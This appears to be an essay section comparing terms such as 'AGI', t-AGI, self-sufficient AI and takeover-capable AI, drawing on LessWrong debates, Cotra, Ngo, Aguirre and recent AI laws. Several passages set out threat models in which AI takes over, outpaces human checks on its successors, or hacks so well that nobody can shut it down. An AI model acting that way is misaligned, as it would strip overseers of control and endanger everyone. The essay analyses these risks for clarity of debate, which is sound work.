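Herd defends having a common term on practical grounds. Writers cannot repeat a full definition in every article or comment, and he thinks that people who work on AI safety mostly use "AGI" for the type of AI that changes everything, though he would like a better word. In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* (2023), he complained that people applied the term both to AI that could act on its own, understand its situation and keep learning, and to AI that could not. These differences affect safety. For example, an AI that keeps learning may change its goals as its beliefs change, so the results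 of tests done before its release might no longer apply a year later.

Herd suggested "sapient AI" for the more dangerous kind, and later considered "parahuman AGI" and several other names, but found flaws in all of them. He noticed that his definitions depended on his own theory about which mental abilities would make AI transformative, and people with other theories had their own lists of abilities. "AGI" may have survived partly because people can use it without agreeing on a theory.

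Some replacements for the term "AGI" also direct attention away from the machine. *The future will be weirder than that* criticises people who discuss how transformative AI will affect factory farming as though factory farms would still exist. It points out that AGI would replace human labour and judgement as well as speed up technology. The term "transformative AI" can include this, but it is easier to read as describing today's world with faster growth.

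Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor to LessWrong, thinks that arguments about chatbots have eroded two simple and useful ideas. He uses "AGI" for the point at which some kind of civilisation could keep developing without humans, and "superintelligence" for the point at which humans could not fix a problem without the superintelligence's cooperation. He accepts that people might need new words to protect these ideas.

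In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Nesov said the language models of the time were clearly not AGIs because they could not keep learning after training. But he also thought their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad made it impossible to rule out that models of about that size could become AGIs, and that nobody knew how hard it would be to add the missing ability. Using the term this way helps researchers identify which advance to watch for.

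Thane Ruthenis, who believes that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, makes a more ambitious argument. If general intelligence is a real and distinct thing, classifying a system as an AGI predicts many things about it at once, including that it could automate both the economy and AI research.

A system that is not an AGI could still be dangerous. In another comment on Zvi's post, Ruthenis was more confident than ever that language models would not become AGIs, but still gave about a 20 per cent chance to a group of outcomes in which they transformed society or killed everyone. A system could do either by approximating a general intelligence well enough.

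Ruthenis compares such a system to an approximation in mathematics. The sine of x, for instance, equals an endless sum that begins

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120

The first three nonzero terms of the Taylor series for sin x are very accurate when x is small. At x = 1 they give 0.8417, and the true value is 0.8415. At x = 6 they give 34.8, although a sine is never greater than 1. Similarly, a language model might match a general mind on problems like those in its training and fail badly on others. Ruthenis would also expect the model to need far more computing power than a real AGI, and to struggle to enter new fields without help.

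Ruthenis's historical example is Cyc, a project whose staff tried to produce general intelligence by writing down common knowledge as rules. They wrote about 30 million rules, which took $200 million and 2,000 years of labour, but the system never began to learn freely on its own. Ruthenis thinks that developers who pay experts for worked examples in one field after another are repeating this mistake with neural networks. The comparison is a warning, but not a close match, because language models learned most of what they know without anyone writing it down for them. Ruthenis also formed this opinion while using o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now several generations old.

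Another LessWrong user, niplav, asked why AGI should be defined by what happens inside a machine when the important question is whether it could cause human extinction. Ruthenis agreed that the right policy would be much the same either way, but said that knowing whether a system is an AGI or an approximation should help people predict how it will improve. For example, the time that AI can work on a task without losing track might grow faster and faster in a real AGI but continue on its present trend in an approximation.

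This argument works only if general intelligence is a natural category. Even if it is, nobody can yet find the general mechanism inside a neural network, so researchers can't yet use the label as the argument requires. Scott Alexander defends intelligence as a concept in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. His defence would justify keeping "AGI" on the weaker assumption that the abilities it covers usually occur together, whether or not they share a mechanism.

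METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, keeps the term and defines it. METR's *AGI* uses the term for AI that can automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complicated projects that last for months. METR adds that earlier systems could pose the risks it describes "to lesser degrees". This definition and caveat prevent most of the misunderstandings that Toner describes, but they do not help when other people quote a warning without the definition.

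### More specific terms

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides AGI into three properties that match its initials. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is skill at mental tasks. An AI can have a high level of one or two of these without the others. For example, a chatbot can be general and intelligent but need constant supervision. Aguirre uses "full AGI" for a system that has high levels of all three.

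In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre defines full AGI as a system that can do essentially every human mental task at least as well as the best experts, and can learn new skills. No human could do this. He asks readers to imagine the ten most capable people they know combined into one who never gets tired and works for less than the minimum wage. He calls systems at the level of ordinary people "weak" AGI and those at the level of experts "partial" AGI, so that an argument about full AGI does not automatically apply to them.

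Toner would rather people name the specific development they expect to change the world than use the term AGI. For example, fully automated AI research might set off an explosion in AI capability, AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment, and AI that could maintain itself might no longer need humans. People who only mean that AI has much further to go can say "superintelligence" or just "AI that’s far more capable than what we have today."

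The following table compares the main alternatives. The definitions of transformative AI and superintelligence are from a glossary by AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers.

| Term | Definition | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM-level AGI | AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences | Arguments about new weapons and other inventions | Nobody knows how to test for the machinery |
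| Transformative AI | AI with at least as great an effect as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Planning for economic and social change | The effect might be clear only afterwards, and many narrow systems could cause it together |
| Automated AI research | AI that can do all AI research and development without people | Forecasting a sudden acceleration in AI | It says little about physical abilities |
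| Self-sufficient AI | AIs that could maintain and copy themselves if every human died | Studying the risk of extinction | AI could take power while it still needed people |
| Takeover-capable AI | AI that human institutions could no longer stop from taking over, even with several months of strong action | Deciding when safeguards must be ready | It depends on human defences, and a full test would be a disaster |
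| t-AGI | AI that beats most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts have a time t | Tracking gradual progress | Tasks that take people equally long can be very different |
| General-purpose AI | AI that can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for | Regulating present products | It covers both harmless and dangerous systems |
| Superintelligence | AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Discussing AI far beyond today's | It may become as vague as AGI |

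Goldfeder and colleagues' preferred term, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is not in the table because it covers much the same ground as AGI.

Richard Ngo proposed the term t-AGI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) to replace a single threshold with a scale. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions as well as an expert who has one second for each. A one-hour AGI can sit exams and do most tasks in office jobs, and a one-month AGI can found a company or make scientific discoveries. Ngo extends the scale to groups, so a (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

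One reader objected that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and helping to design a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the designer spends the month developing ideas that exist nowhere else, which the reader thought language models would never do without new methods. Ngo replied that a good summary also requires new ideas. He expected AI to become able to do tasks of the same length at more similar times than people would otherwise expect, though not all at once. Another reader pointed out that learning a profession takes longer than a year, so even a one-year AGI might be unable to do it.

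Even a careful definition can change as people repeat it. Ngo lists developing apps and reviewing scientific papers as tasks for a one-day AGI, but AISafety.info's glossary lists them for a one-month AGI.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings for the chips, and they would eventually have to invent new technology as materials ran out. Cotra thinks a population of such AIs might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find this absurd, and she welcomes that reaction because it exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides.

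Cotra's definition is directly connected to extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon shut down too. But whether an AI meets the definition depends partly on what people choose to build. An AI might be capable of running a power station but not have been given enough robots to do it. Cotra accepts this because she expects companies to automate their supply chains as soon as they can. She also warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, because AI might be able to control the world while people still did the physical work.

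The idea of takeover-capable AI deals with that possibility more directly, but it is harder to define. If it includes AI that helps people take power, today's systems might already qualify. For example, a country might eventually dominate all the others if it alone could develop advanced AI. The version in the table, which a LessWrong commenter proposed, is meant to avoid this problem. Its test is whether human institutions could still prevent a takeover within a few months. But the result then depends on the institutions as well as the AI, so the same model could become takeover-capable because a government cut its security budget.

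Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" because superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to indicate a direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago. A reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already starting to appear.

### Three ways to say that AGI would be dangerous

The choice of term determines what someone would have to prove. The sentence "AGI would be dangerous" could mean any of the following:

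- AI that automated all AI research would be dangerous, because it could produce more capable successors faster than people could check them.
- Self-sufficient AI would be dangerous, because it could survive without humans and so would lose little by killing them.
- STEM-level AGI would be dangerous, because it could invent weapons that nobody was prepared for.

The claim about automated research requires evidence that AI can not only write code but also choose research questions and judge experiments. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering but failed at much of the rest, which counts against the claim that research had been fully automated. Evidence is also needed that faster research leads to much more capable AI, even if the number of computer chips grows slowly, and that work on methods for checking AI would not speed up by as much. Results from surgery or chemistry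 would make little difference to whether the claim holds.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi quotes, considers "full AI R&D automation" a useful milestone. He thinks strategy should potentially change substantially if the chance of reaching it within three years rises from 20 to 50 per cent. If he had written "AGI", his readers would have had to guess which preparations he meant.

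The claim about self-sufficient AI depends heavily on robotics, so even an AI that solved every open problem in mathematics would not settle it. The evidence would include how well machines can maintain power stations and chip factories, and how much of this work companies have given them. The surgical robots' trouble with live tissue also shows how far physical control lags behind other abilities.

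The claim about STEM-level AGI depends most on whether general intelligence is a natural category. If skill in one science makes skill in others more likely, success in chemistry and physics would be evidence that an AI could master an unfamiliar field and use it to design a weapon. If skills in different sciences are unrelated, researchers would have to test each science. They would also need to know how many experiments a new weapon would require.

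Each of the three claims would also need a separate argument about goals. But a critic who knows which claim is being discussed can say what is wrong with it. If the claim is unclear, an argument about self-sufficient AI can go on for a long time with one side citing robots and the other mathematics.

### Dangerous specialists and harmless chatbots

A system can be dangerous without being an AGI. AISafety.info points out that an AI could become uncontrollable just by being so good at hacking that nobody could shut it down or remove it from the internet. Such an AI might have no skill in chemistry or law. In Aguirre's terms, it would have high autonomy and intelligence but little generality.

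niplav suggested that any software capable of causing human extinction against people's efforts should count as an AGI. Another commenter replied with the example of a flight-control program that finds a large asteroid and steers it into the Earth. This program could kill everyone, but almost nobody would call it generally intelligent. It would be better to call the program a dangerous specialist than to stretch the definition of AGI until it fits.

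Even if every AGI is dangerous, systems that are not AGI may be dangerous too. Evidence that a model cannot learn new sciences weakens Bensinger's argument as it applies to that model, but the model may still be able to break into a hospital's computers or help somebody make a known poison.

People make the opposite mistake when they treat every broad chatbot as the system described in arguments about extinction. Toner says the original ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022. But it could not plan for months, invent new technology or act without constant instructions, and Bensinger's argument is about a far more capable system. Someone who hears a chatbot called "AGI" might panic needlessly, or might conclude that the warnings were wrong because AGI has arrived without causing extinction.

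That conclusion would be mistaken even if the chatbot qualified as an AGI on some reasonable definition. The warnings were about a system with particular abilities, so calling a weaker system AGI does not test them. People who issue warnings can make the same mistake by citing a chatbot's exam results as proof that a machine capable of taking over is nearly here.

A harmless chatbot can also become dangerous if developers connect it to a memory, a web browser and a laboratory, and run thousands of copies. A risk assessment therefore has to cover the whole system, including what it can access and who can turn it off.

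### The words in laws and agreements

Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining general intelligence. The European Union's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models", and its rules for their developers began to apply in August 2025. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on AI safety and New York's RAISE Act refer to "frontier" models and set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations.

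A regulator can count these operations without settling any argument about minds, but the count is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised program is. A program trained only on data about viruses might need 10²³ operations, 1 per cent of the European threshold, and still be more dangerous than a chatbot that exceeded the threshold.

The American government has recently used a grander term than AGI. In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to the Associated Press. In the same month, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments could discuss accidents and safeguards under either name, but they would need to specify which systems they meant before agreeing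 to limit any.
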